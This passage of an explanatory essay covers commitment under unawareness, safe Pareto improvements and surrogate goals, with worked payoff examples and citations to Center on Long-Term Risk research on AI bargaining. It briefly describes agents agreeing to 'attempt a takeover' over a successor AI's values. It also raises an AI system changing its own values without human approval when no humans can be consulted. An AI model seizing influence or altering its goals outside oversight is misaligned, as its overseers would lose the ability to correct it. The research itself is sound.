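If the known action yields 100 at a cost of 25 and the agent gets half the output, he nets 50 − 25 = 25. He will therefore choose an action that nets him at least 25, and since the principal gets the same share of the output as he does, she also gets at least 25 on average. She gets 50 if he takes the known action. Her worst case is that he can produce just over 50 without effort. He prefers this because his half is slightly more than 25, and she gets the same amount.

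A bonus would give her a weaker guarantee. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 100, and she offers a bonus of 30 for that output and nothing for less. If he takes the known action, she keeps 70. But he nets only 5 from it, so he would prefer an effortless gamble that produces 100 with a probability just above one in six and nothing otherwise. She would then get only about 12 on average. Carroll proves that no contract without a lottery guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share does. With these figures, the best share is one half.

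Unlike the chess beginner who had never heard of *en passant*, the principal has thought of every way the agent's actions could affect her, even if she has never thought of some of the actions themselves. In Carroll's model, actions matter only through their cost to the agent and what they produce, so she can work out the worst case without a list of them. If the agent found a way to double his output by polluting her well, the contract would protect her income but not her water.

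The agent can rely on his share because he can see what he has produced, and she never owes him more than half of it. Although her promise covers new cases, she may still be tempted to break it in some of them. If she discovered that he could produce 50 without effort, for example, she would wish she had offered him next to nothing.

### When a list weakens a general promise

Fairness is much harder to measure than output, and somebody has to decide what it requires in each new case. Chung and Fortnow, in *Loopholes*, study a legislator who writes a law for a judge to apply 200 years later. He knows there may be wrongs he has not thought of. He can just forbid whatever is unfair, or he can also list particular acts as illegal. The judge must follow the list. If an act is not on it, she can investigate whether it is unfair, which takes effort and sometimes gives the wrong answer, or she can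 allow or forbid it without investigating.

If the legislator lists the bad acts he knows about, the judge can end up allowing the ones he missed. Suppose that half the cases that reach the judge involve a bad act, that there are one or two kinds of bad act, with equal probability, and that the legislator has thought of one. If a second kind exists, it accounts for a quarter of all cases, so on average an unlisted bad act comes up in one case in eight. If examining a case is enough trouble, the judge will allow everything not on the list, and she will be wrong in those cases.

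If he lists nothing, half of the acts she sees are bad, so skipping the examination would lead to more mistakes than it does under the longer law. She therefore examines every case. If her examinations go wrong 10% of the time, she makes fewer mistakes than the 12.5% she would make under the longer law, so the legislator does better to leave out even the wrong he has thought of.

Chung and Fortnow prove that in their model it makes no difference if the legislator adds that the list is not exhaustive. A legislator who had thought of more could add the same sentence, so the judge cannot infer from it how much this one overlooked. Chung and Fortnow trace the worry about incomplete lists to James Iredell, who argued in 1788 that a bill of rights would be dangerous because it would imply that the government could infringe any right left out of it.

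The argument depends on judges asking whether lawmakers had thought of a case. Chung and Fortnow cite an 1892 US Supreme Court decision about a law against bringing in foreign workers under contract. The law exempted actors, singers and domestic servants, among others, but not clergy. The court nevertheless allowed a New York church to hire a pastor from England. Chung and Fortnow suggest that the justices thought the lawmakers had overlooked clergy, though they admit that the justices may simply have favoured churches.

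The same could happen to an agent that promises to treat its counterpart fairly and then gives examples. If it lists five things it will not do, an arbitrator may conclude that it considered a sixth, unlisted action and decided to allow it.

### When to believe such a pledge

Before relying on a pledge about cases not yet conceived, a counterpart should ask whether the promised property will have a clear meaning in those cases. A share of output is clearly defined for anything that produces output. Efficiency is clearly defined as long as the participants can put a money value on each new possibility. Fairness applies to almost anything, but people may disagree about what it requires.

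The counterpart also needs to know that someone will notice a breach. A commitment is ex post verifiable if others can detect a breach by observing what was done. The agent in Carroll's model can do this just by comparing his pay with his output, whereas a court that checks for efficiency needs all the reports. Even a detectable breach may go unnoticed if the person responsible for checking finds it too much trouble, as Chung and Fortnow's judge does.

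Finally, the promisor must be able to bear whatever losses the property turns out to require. This is a particular problem for threats. Suppose Alice pledges that nobody will ever gain by daring against her. Her pledge covers kinds of predictor she has never imagined, and anyone can see whether she keeps it. But each crash lowers her payoff by 10, and a new kind of predictor might make crashes more frequent or more harmful. She could add that she will give way if a crash would lower her payoff by more than 20, but predictors would then have a reason to look for ways of daring that push her loss past that limit, such as driving a heavier car.

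### What a more aware self would have promised

An open-minded agent might pledge to do what a more aware version of itself would have committed to, which seems to cover everything. It could make this pledge sincerely, since it already makes decisions in roughly this way.

The pledge applies to every new case but often doesn't settle what the agent should do. That depends on what the imagined version is aware of, as it did when Alice had thought of reckless drivers but not of the licensing test, and on how it weights the new hypotheses. The agent could make the pledge more definite by borrowing from Pram and Schipper. The pledge could cover everything that either party has mentioned by the time the commitment falls due, and name a method or a person to assign the weights.

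Without such additions, a breach would also be very hard to detect. The driver can see whether the hitchhiker has paid, but not what a more aware hitchhiker would have promised. Suppose instead that they have agreed on a judge who estimates how common unconditional rescuers should have seemed at the start. The hitchhiker owes the driver 100 unless the judge's estimate is above 0.9, her revision threshold. If the estimate is 0.05 and she refuses to pay, everyone can see that she has broken her promise.

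The judge can consider only what somebody mentions. Suppose a predictor would lose 1 by telling Alice about the licensing test, because she would then hold firm. Alice would have to offer the predictor at least 1 to tell her. She would gain only 1 from knowing, so, like Ben, she would end up no better off.

It may also be too late to comply. A more aware traveller might have committed to leaving a deposit with a friend before she set out, but she cannot do that once she is in the desert. The pledge must therefore cover only what is still possible, just as Macé and colleagues limit the policies that an open-minded agent may switch to.

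Even if the driver is certain that the traveller will keep the pledge, she can't be sure of being paid, because the pledge excuses the traveller after certain discoveries and the driver has to estimate how likely those are. A promise about her own outcome would be more useful to her: that she will not lose by stopping, whatever either of them thinks of later. The detour costs her 20. Suppose the traveller promises to pay at least 25 in any event, and the full 100 unless the judge excuses the traveller. The driver then gains by stopping even if she is sure that the judge will excuse the traveller.

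The smaller payment is also less vulnerable to the traveller's discoveries. Her revision threshold for it is 0.975 instead of 0.9, because the payment is only 25 of the 1,000 that rescue is worth to her.

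## Safe Pareto improvements as commitments that need no forecast of strategies

The hitchhiker's promise of at least 25 ensured that the driver would not lose by stopping, whatever either of them thought of later. Two parties heading for a conflict can sometimes protect each other similarly. They promise only that both will end up at least as well off as they would have without the agreement, and they leave open how each will bargain.

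A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Whether an agreement is a Pareto improvement depends on what would have happened without it, which the parties may not know. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. If each expects the other to swerve, and so expects to win more than $5, both will prefer to play, and they may crash.

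In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), a kind of agreement that avoids this difficulty. An SPI changes how parties bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, whichever of the original strategies under consideration they use.

### What the definition requires

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define SPIs for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each party submits a program, which inspects the other party's program and then acts. Let p be the pair of programs that the parties would originally have used, P the set of pairs that the definition admits, and Uᵢ(p) party i's payoff from p. A transformation f, which replaces each program with a modified one, is an SPI if

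Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P,

and at least one party does strictly better for some p.

Because the inequality holds for every p, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities a party gives to the different pairs. The parties can therefore disagree about these probabilities. Even if each expects to win the original contest, both can see that f will not leave them worse off. But each must believe that the other will carry out f, and P must contain whatever they would have done without f.

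Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it. They allow any way of playing that satisfies two assumptions. One is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, which is worse than some other action whatever everyone else does, and that deleting such actions does not change how anyone plays.

The other assumption is that players treat isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if their actions correspond one to one and, for each player, a formula mv + b, with m positive, turns the player's payoffs v in one game into their payoffs in the other. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise changes the numbers, but a temperature halfway between two others stays halfway between them.

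### The Seaway Dispute

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) applies these assumptions to two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each country can claim the whole passage, including the part inside the other's territory, or only the disputed part. Each country can assert its claim by sending its navy or making an announcement.

Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better for a country than claiming the whole passage, whatever the other country does. By the first assumption, both therefore claim only the disputed part, and the remaining choice resembles Chicken. If one country sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

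Suppose each country expects to get about 5. No fixed deal can satisfy both, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. But they can agree to settle the dispute by a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to hold a lottery over real outcomes that depends on what they wrote.

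The lotteries use claims to the whole passage, which neither country would otherwise make. If both countries make such a claim, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the one using its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1.

| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery over real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% (2, 2), 40% (8, −1), 40% (−1, 8) |
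| Only country 1 writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 (8, −1), 1/3 (−1, 8) |
| Only country 2 writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 (8, −1), 2/3 (−1, 8) |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% (2, 2), 50% (−10, −10) |

Every token payoff is 0.6v + 2, where v is the original payoff, so the games are isomorphic. By the second assumption, a country that would have sent its navy writes "navy", and one that would have made an announcement writes "announcement". Neither country does worse in the token version, whichever of the four outcomes they would have reached. The 2025 paper lists −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.

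The exact figure matters because it affects when a country chooses its navy. Let q be the probability that the other country chooses its navy. In the original game, choosing the navy is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q and making an announcement is worth 2 − 2q, so the navy is better when q is below 3/13, or about 0.23. In the token game, the two choices are worth 5 − 9q and 3.2 − 1.2q, which gives the same threshold. With −5.5 in the last row, the threshold would fall to about 0.19.

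If the countries had instead agreed only to make their wars less destructive, so that a clash gave them −4 and nothing else changed, the limit would have risen to 3/7 (about 0.43). Each would have sent its navy more readily, so they might have fought more often. The token game avoids this by also raising the other payoffs in the right proportion.

People may not play isomorphic games alike. For example, a government might be more willing to write "navy" on a piece of paper than to order a fleet to sail. The assumption that they do is more plausible for players who care only about payoffs, including expected payoffs from a lottery, and who expect the same of each other.

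### Making sure that both sides comply

The countries have good reason to break their promises once they have seen the lottery's result. Suppose the lottery requires country 2 to announce a claim to the whole passage while country 1 sends its navy to claim it. Country 2 would get −1 by complying, but 10 if it claimed only the disputed part, because of international outrage at country 1. Neither country could ever gain more than this difference of 11 by cheating, so a penalty above 11 would keep both to the agreement.

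Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed the scheme so that an outsider could impose such a penalty. Outsiders can verify afterwards whether the countries kept their commitments, as long as they can see the papers, the lottery and the countries' actions. To run the lottery, the countries can use a public source of random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss that neither can rig. A court could then enforce the agreement, or a country might keep it for fear of losing its reputation.

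Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal is harder to check. The parties achieve an SPI by telling their representatives to pursue altered goals, so each must verify that the other's representative pursues them. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, this may be impossible when the decisions are made in somebody's mind. Surrogate goals, which an agent adopts to attract threats away from what it originally cared about, are an SPI of this kind.

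### Renegotiating after a clash

Programs that can read each other's code do not need a token game, because each can compute what the other would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this to construct renegotiation programs, each of which contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. When two renegotiation programs play each other, each computes the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules propose the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

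*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. By default, A demands 50% of the influence over those values, while B demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the defaults lead to disaster. In the renegotiation versions, A and B still demand 50% and 80%, but each proposes that if the demands clash, both should attempt a takeover without using the device. Because the proposals match, the agents have a less destructive fight, and neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

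However, the proposals might not match if each agent prefers a different improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. A rule agreed in advance then picks an efficient outcome from those both programs accept, meaning that no other outcome they both accept is a Pareto improvement on it.

They illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants must choose a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. After such a clash, person 1's assistant can accept any outcome that gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 at least 1. Person 2's assistant can accept any outcome that gives person 1 exactly 1 and person 2 at least 1. The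 third slot meets both conditions, so each person gets at least 1.

The assistants can safely offer these outcomes because neither offer gives the other side more than it would get by conceding completely, so the other side has no reason to insist on a clash to receive the offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to use a program of this kind, and that each then gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes.

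This floor is useful only in some games. In Chicken with Alice's payoffs, neither driver would lose more than 1, whereas each would lose 10 in a crash. But in the Seaway Dispute, if one country claims the whole passage and the other claims only the disputed part, the first gets −10 and the second gets 10. That outcome is efficient because no other outcome gives the second country as much. The floor is therefore −10 for each country, which is no better than war, although the token game raised the payoff from war to −4.

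The proof also requires each party to be certain that a counterpart who refuses to renegotiate will treat it exactly as the counterpart would have treated that party's default program. Each must also be certain that if it adds the outcomes just described to its acceptable set, the counterpart will not respond by removing outcomes from its own. The parties choose their programs simultaneously, and if renegotiating seems as good as not renegotiating, they renegotiate.

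The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent that fears manipulation might look only at whether its rival uses safe Pareto improvements, and bargain harder if it does. The Center also wants to know what happens when one party commits first and can influence the other. It reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds in that case, but has not yet checked this fully.

### What a new idea does to the guarantee

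These works do not analyse awareness growth, but one can infer its effects from their definitions. An SPI improves on every original strategy in P, including those that no party has yet thought of. The guarantee therefore still holds if a new idea only gives somebody a new reason to choose among the strategies already in P.

Suppose country 1 realizes that its rival may be determined to choose its navy whatever it expects country 1 to do. Such a rival is the equivalent of a crazy predictor in the seaway example. Country 1 may now decide to write "announcement" instead of "navy", but it has no reason to leave the token game. If its rival chooses the navy, the token game gives country 1 a payoff of 2 instead of 0 if it writes "announcement", and −4 instead of −10 if it writes "navy". A country can thus remain open-minded about its strategy while keeping its commitment to the SPI.

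The token game does not make the country's threat to send its navy more credible. If a rival could have made the country back down by giving it a new idea, the rival can do the same in the token game. The SPI does not change who backs down, though it makes backing down less damaging.

Discoveries about payoffs can break the guarantee. Suppose country 1 thinks for the first time of oil beneath its own part of the passage, and concludes that it would get −7 instead of −1 if its rival took everything. When only country 1 writes "navy", the lottery now gives it

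2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−7) = 3,

which is less than the 5 it would have got in the original game. Country 1 might also discover that its rival likes war, in which case a lottery that halves the chance of fighting is no improvement for the rival. And if the parties have overlooked someone, such as a third country whose ships use the passage, the inequality does not protect that party at all.

### An action that nobody foresaw

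New actions can have more complicated effects. If the new action is strictly dominated, the countries will not choose it and the token game remains an SPI. They may even be able to use the action in a better lottery, just as they already do with the full claims.

Suppose that, after signing the agreement, country 1 thinks of leasing the disputed part to a shipping company. If country 2 makes an announcement, the lease gives country 1 a payoff of 6 and country 2 a payoff of 1. If country 2 sends its navy, the company's ships get caught in the fighting and each country gets −12. If country 2 claims the whole passage, the lease does as well for country 1 as its other claims to the disputed part. The lease is country 1's best reply to an announcement, so it is not dominated. It also does not make any of the four earlier outcomes irrelevant.

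The agreement is no longer safe for country 1. In the original game it might have leased the passage and got 6, whereas the token game never gives it more than 5. The countries could let country 1 write "lease" as well, but the formula 0.6v + 2 would then require payoffs of 5.6 and 2.6. These add up to 8.2, but the countries can get at most 7 between them.

They could look for a new formula. The lease already gives them 7 in total, so neither payoff can rise without lowering the other, and the formulas must leave 6 and 1 unchanged. Country 1's formula can do this and still raise its other payoffs, because 6 is its highest. For example, (2/3)v + 2 keeps 6 at 6 and raises everything below it. But country 2 has payoffs both above and below 1, and any change of slope that raised those on one side would lower those on the other. Its payoffs therefore have to stay the same, and only country 1 can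 gain.

If country 2 can also grant a lease, even this one-sided improvement is no longer possible, because each country then has both 6 and 1 among the payoffs that cannot change. A straight-line formula that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, so no token game of this kind is an SPI.

Country 1 may still do well to keep the original agreement, but it now needs a forecast to decide. Suppose it expects country 2 to choose its navy with probability q in either game. Granting the lease is worth 6(1 − q) − 12q = 6 − 18q, and writing "navy" in the token game is worth 5 − 9q. If q is below 1/9, country 1 would rather be free to grant the lease. Otherwise keeping the agreement is still better, even though it no longer guarantees an improvement. Country 2 must therefore estimate how likely country 1 is to back out, as it would with any other promise.

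A different scheme would handle the lease better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, suggest that players who can pay each other should sell a security to an outside bettor. In the seaway example, the countries would promise to bring about an outcome worth 7 in total, whatever they write. They would then make payments that leave each country with what the written choices would have given it in the original game, and the bettor would receive the rest. If both write "navy", their payoffs add up to −20 and the bettor receives 27. If the bettor pays 3 for the security at the start, each country is 1.5 better off in every case.

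This agreement could cover leases that neither country has thought of, because it refers only to what an outcome would have been worth. But somebody would have to estimate the value of a lease that nobody granted, or of a war that nobody fought. The bettor must also have no influence over what the countries write, and the countries must not try to raise the price by committing, before the sale, to fight.

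Renegotiation also works with some new actions, because it starts from whatever outcome the defaults produce. If country 1's default is to grant the lease and country 2's is to send its navy, the programs can look for an outcome that both countries prefer to −12. But the programs' rules have to be general enough to apply to an outcome that nobody listed.

### Better than what?

An SPI improves on the original strategies, but Oesterheld has asked why agents should compare it only with those. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the justification gap. For instance, Country 1 could announce before any talks that its fleet has irrevocable orders to sail. If it were sure that its rival would then give way, it would get 5 for certain, whereas the token game might give it 2 or −4. The proof that the token game is an SPI compares it only with ways of playing the original game, not with this alternative.

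One reply is to include such announcements in P, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do by letting the original programs be arbitrary conditional commitments. If country 1's default is to send its fleet whatever happens, the transformation applies to that default and improves on any war it causes. With a larger P, fewer discoveries also fall outside the guarantee. As another reply, Oesterheld has suggested that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding whether to make other commitments.

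Neither reply shows that each party will agree to an SPI. A transformation can leave everybody better off for every pair of original strategies and still be unattractive to a party who expects it to change how others bargain. DiGiovanni and colleagues make assumptions about beliefs that rule out this case.

### Rival improvements

The parties may also disagree about which SPI to use. Country 1 could propose a token game that adds 2 to each of its own payoffs and leaves its rival's unchanged:

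| Original payoffs | With 0.6v + 2 for both | With 2 more for country 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 4, 2 |
| 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 7, 0 |
| 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −8, −10 |

Both versions are SPIs. If country 1 is confident that its rival will give way, it prefers the version that might give it 7. Country 2 may be equally confident and propose the other version. If neither gives way, they return to the original game and may fight, even though either proposal would have left both countries no worse off.

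Choosing an SPI can therefore recreate the bargaining problem it was meant to solve. Having each program name a set of outcomes solves part of the problem, because it guarantees each party its floor without requiring agreement on how to share anything above it. But when the floor is as low as in the Seaway Dispute, most of the disagreement remains.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this difficulty by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made token-game SPIs much more common and more valuable, but it tended to make choosing among them harder, since payments let the players divide the gains in many more ways. A new SPI that one party thinks of later may also make the choice harder. It gives that party a reason to ask for different terms, even though the agreed SPI remains safe.

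### Whether SPIs encourage higher demands

An agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may start with a higher demand, just as people who have insured a house may take less care to prevent a fire. Suppose an agent can demand 50% of a resource, which its counterparts always accept, or 60%, which one in five will resist. If resistance leads to a fight in which the agent gets nothing, the higher demand is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average, so it demands 50%. If it expects an SPI to replace the fight with something worth 20 to it, the higher demand is worth 48 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so it demands 60%.

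Given the demand of 60%, the SPI still leaves nobody worse off than they would be without it. But a counterpart who accepts the demand gets 40%, and would have got 50% if nobody had thought of SPIs. Counterparts who foresee this may refuse to take part unless they know that doing so will not raise the demands they face.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two ways to make that condition precise. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. The system in the example could satisfy participation independence by demanding 60% from everyone. It would still violate foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50% had it known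 that there would be no SPI to reduce the harm from a fight.

Participation independence gives a counterpart good reason to accept, since its bargaining position is no worse than if it had refused. The Center is less certain why agents should need foreknowledge independence, though it says some researchers consider it important. One advantage is protection against mistaken optimism about SPIs. If the system demands 60% and its counterparts turn out not to use SPIs, it will get into real fights with one in five of them, which it would have avoided by demanding 50%.

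Unawareness can help here, although the Center does not draw this conclusion. An agent that set its demand before it had thought of SPIs cannot have raised the demand in anticipation of one. A counterpart that knows the demand came first could therefore agree to an SPI without suspecting that the demand was inflated. But an agent that has not thought of SPIs may also make a commitment that rules them out.

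### Early commitments that rule out SPIs

In the seaway example, country 1 could rule out the SPI with a promise that seems harmless. To reassure its rival, it might bind itself never to claim the whole passage, which it never intended to do anyway. But the lotteries in the token game depend on full claims by both countries. Without them, the countries can get no more than 5 in total, and they already get that much whenever only one sends its navy. The payoffs of 5 and 0 then cannot change for either country, so no token game of this kind can improve on the original.

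The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two ways early decisions could have this effect. They may leave an agent unable to carry out an SPI, or they may remove its counterparts' reasons to agree to one. Developers might cause the first problem, for example, by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans.

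The Center thinks AI systems capable of such commitments will probably use SPIs by default, unless they or the people supervising them commit too hastily. It plans to look for cases in which current models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, and to compile a checklist of risk factors. It also acknowledges that warnings about hasty commitments could backfire by delaying commitments that would have supported an SPI.

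Sometimes a small exception keeps the option open. For example, Country 1 could promise never to claim the whole passage except under an agreement that both countries have signed. Its rival would be almost as well protected as under an unconditional promise, because it could refuse to sign. The countries could still agree to a token game if one of them thought of it later.

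## Surrogate goals and threats not yet conceived

The token game needs both countries to sign an agreement. An agent that fears threats can do something similar alone by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose violation does the agent no harm by its original standards. The agent hopes that threateners will target this goal instead of what it originally cared about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

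A surrogate goal is a commitment about how to respond to future threats, which nobody can list in advance. When someone thinks of a new possibility, the goal may stop working or the agent may want to drop it.

### Platinum spheres and burnt money

Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so that anyone able to kill her can demand money from her. She therefore teaches herself to dread the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If U is her original utility function, which measures how much she values each outcome, and V represents the new aversion, she now maximizes

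U′ = U + V.

An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may well pay, because the sphere horrifies her, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

People can't easily change their goals like this, but designers might build such a goal into an AI system. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a shop unless the shopkeeper leaves the local market. The shopkeeper has told the AI agent that makes his decisions to mind the rival burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. The advertisements are the default threat, which would harm something the shopkeeper originally cares about. Burning the money is the surrogate threat.

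Suppose the rival would gain $200 if the shopkeeper left. The agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, and the rival always carries out his threat if it refuses. Either threat is then worth

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80

to the rival. Leaving would cost the shopkeeper $300, and the advertisements would cost him $500 in lost sales. The default threat therefore costs him 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = $380 on average, and the surrogate threat costs him only 0.6 × 300 = $180.

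The shopkeeper could instead have told the agent never to give in, but that would have hurt the rival, who might have fought back. Or he could have paid the rival to leave him alone, but he would have had to judge how much the rival could extract from him. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal avoids both problems.

### Making the surrogate threat more attractive

As long as both threats cost $100, the rival has no reason to prefer burning money. The agent could give him a reason by more often resisting the threat to advertise. But a rival who had never heard of the surrogate goal would still threaten to advertise, and the agent's extra resistance would then lead to more real damage.

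A safer method is to let the rival make an equally effective threat at a lower cost. DiGiovanni defines this using a cost ratio, α. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.25, the agent gives in to a threat to burn $80 as often as to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Burning money is now the better threat for the rival, at

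0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 80 = $88.

The target needs to change only its responses to threats, not its goals in general. DiGiovanni recommends a ratio barely above 1 if the rival is sure of those responses. The change is then approximately a safe Pareto improvement, because it makes refusals less harmful to both sides and gives neither much reason to change its demands.

The ratio must be higher if the rival doubts that the surrogate goal is real. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a pretence and that the agent will ignore any threat to burn money. He then expects that threat to succeed 54% of the time instead of 60%. If he has to burn b dollars when it fails, the threat is worth 0.54 × 200 − 0.46b to him. This is more than $80 only if b is below about $61, so the ratio must be above 1.64. If his doubt exceeds one third, no ratio is high enough, since even a surrogate threat that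 cost him nothing to carry out would be worth less than $80 to him.

### Keeping the goals apart

A new goal can easily interfere with the old ones. For example, an agent that hated burnt money in all circumstances might spend the shopkeeper's profits on fire safety at banks. Baumann chose the sphere because such objects hardly ever exist, so an aversion to them doesn't affect the agent's behavior until someone makes a threat.

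Alternatively, the aversion could apply only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. If it could, it might even choose a surrogate goal whose violation was good by its original standards. For example, it could dread donations to the shopkeeper's favourite charity, but only when someone makes them to punish a refusal. Baumann thinks this version would be particularly fragile.

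The surrogate goal must also be independent of the original ones. If the woman had chosen "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would have targeted both goals. Even if the goals are independent, an extortionist who wants to make the largest possible threat may threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests making her aversion grow without limit as the sphere gets larger, so that an extortionist can increase the threat by promising a bigger sphere.

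Some threatened actions also have effects that a harmless substitute cannot have. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fighter who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. His opponent will still prefer the punch, because it might knock the fighter out.

### Convincing the threatener

The extortionist chooses his threat based on what he believes about the woman's goals. If she has really adopted the new goal but he thinks it is a trick, he will threaten her life, as he would have done anyway. She still cares about staying alive and responds as before, so adopting the goal has not made her worse off.

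She may find it hard to convince him that she has the surrogate goal. People usually judge what others value by watching what they do. She avoids death every day, but for the surrogate goal not to interfere with her life, she must do nothing about platinum spheres. She could spend some money on preventing them to show that she cares, but that would be a waste by her original standards. The fighter has a further difficulty, because his opponent knows that punches hurt people in general and has not studied him. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* concludes that in such cases a large part of the population might have to adopt the surrogate goal together.

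Once she has adopted the surrogate goal, she also has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of it can threaten her with a sphere. Baumann therefore thinks she should announce the change before making it. With AI systems, a threatener might simulate the target to check its goals, or developers could include the surrogate goal from the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether inspecting an AI system's goals could replace the harder test of establishing how the system would have bargained if it had opted out of safe Pareto improvements.

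### Neutrality towards the threatener

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that makes them more attractive will lead to more threats. When rivals could only threaten to spend $100 on advertisements, the threat was worth making only for those who stood to gain more than about $67 from the shopkeeper's departure. If they can threaten to burn $80 instead, the threat is worth making for anyone who stands to gain more than about $53.

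If a surrogate goal makes threats less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it, to discourage adoption. They would target the shop itself, because an agent that has not yet adopted the goal doesn't care about burnt money.

Neutrality is harder to achieve when several people share a goal. A threat to kill the woman also puts pressure on her relatives. If each of them dreads a different object, a threat to make the sphere she dreads affects only her, so an extortionist may prefer to threaten her life. Baumann suggests that people with similar goals should have similar surrogate goals, but each might be tempted to pick an unusual one in the hope of receiving fewer threats.

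### When only the threatener knows the costs

The shopkeeper may not know how much his rival would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, studies this with a simple game. The target can give in, which transfers R to the threatener. If it refuses, the threatener can do nothing or carry out his threat, in which case the target loses T and the threatener gets θₒ. Only the threatener knows θₒ, which is usually negative but might be positive if, for example, he wants a reputation for toughness.

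A surrogate goal gives the threatener a second possible threat. Carrying it out gives him θₛ and does the target no harm by its original standards. He chooses the surrogate threat if θₛ is greater than θₒ, meaning that carrying it out is less bad for him than carrying out the original threat.

Let p be the probability that he carries out his threat. Without a surrogate goal, the target expects to lose p · T in this way. With one, it loses T only if he also preferred the default threat, so it expects to lose p · T · P(θₛ ≤ θₒ). The expected benefit of the surrogate goal is the difference between the two:

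p · T − p · T · P(θₛ ≤ θₒ) = p · T · P(θₛ > θₒ).

This assumes that p does not depend on which threat the threatener prefers, so it probably overstates the benefit. Suppose 80% of rivals find it cheaper to burn money and would carry out a threat to advertise 10% of the time, while the other 20% find it cheaper to advertise and would carry out that threat half the time. The average p is then 0.18, and with T at $500 the formula gives a benefit of 0.18 × 500 × 0.8 = $72. But the surrogate goal deflects only the first group, who are less likely to carry out the threat to advertise, so the true benefit is 0.8 × 0.1 × 500 = $40.

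On the other side is a loss of bargaining power. Let C be the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, and let β, between 0 and 1, measure how credible it is. If they fail to agree, the target expects to lose βT and the threatener βC. If the target pays R instead, it gains βT − R and he gains βC + R. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of these gains, makes them equal, so

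R = β(T − C)/2.

With T at $500, C at $100 and β at 0.5, the target pays $100. If the surrogate harm costs the threatener only $60, the target pays $110. In general, whenever θₛ is greater than θₒ, the payment rises by β(θₛ − θₒ)/2. The expected bargaining loss is therefore

β · E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)]/2,

where E stands for the average.

In Baumann's example, θₒ and θₛ vary independently around their averages, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average θₛ is higher by µ, which measures how much the surrogate goal favours the threatener. If p · T is 1 and β is 0.5, his formulas give these results:

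| µ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate threat | Expected benefit | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
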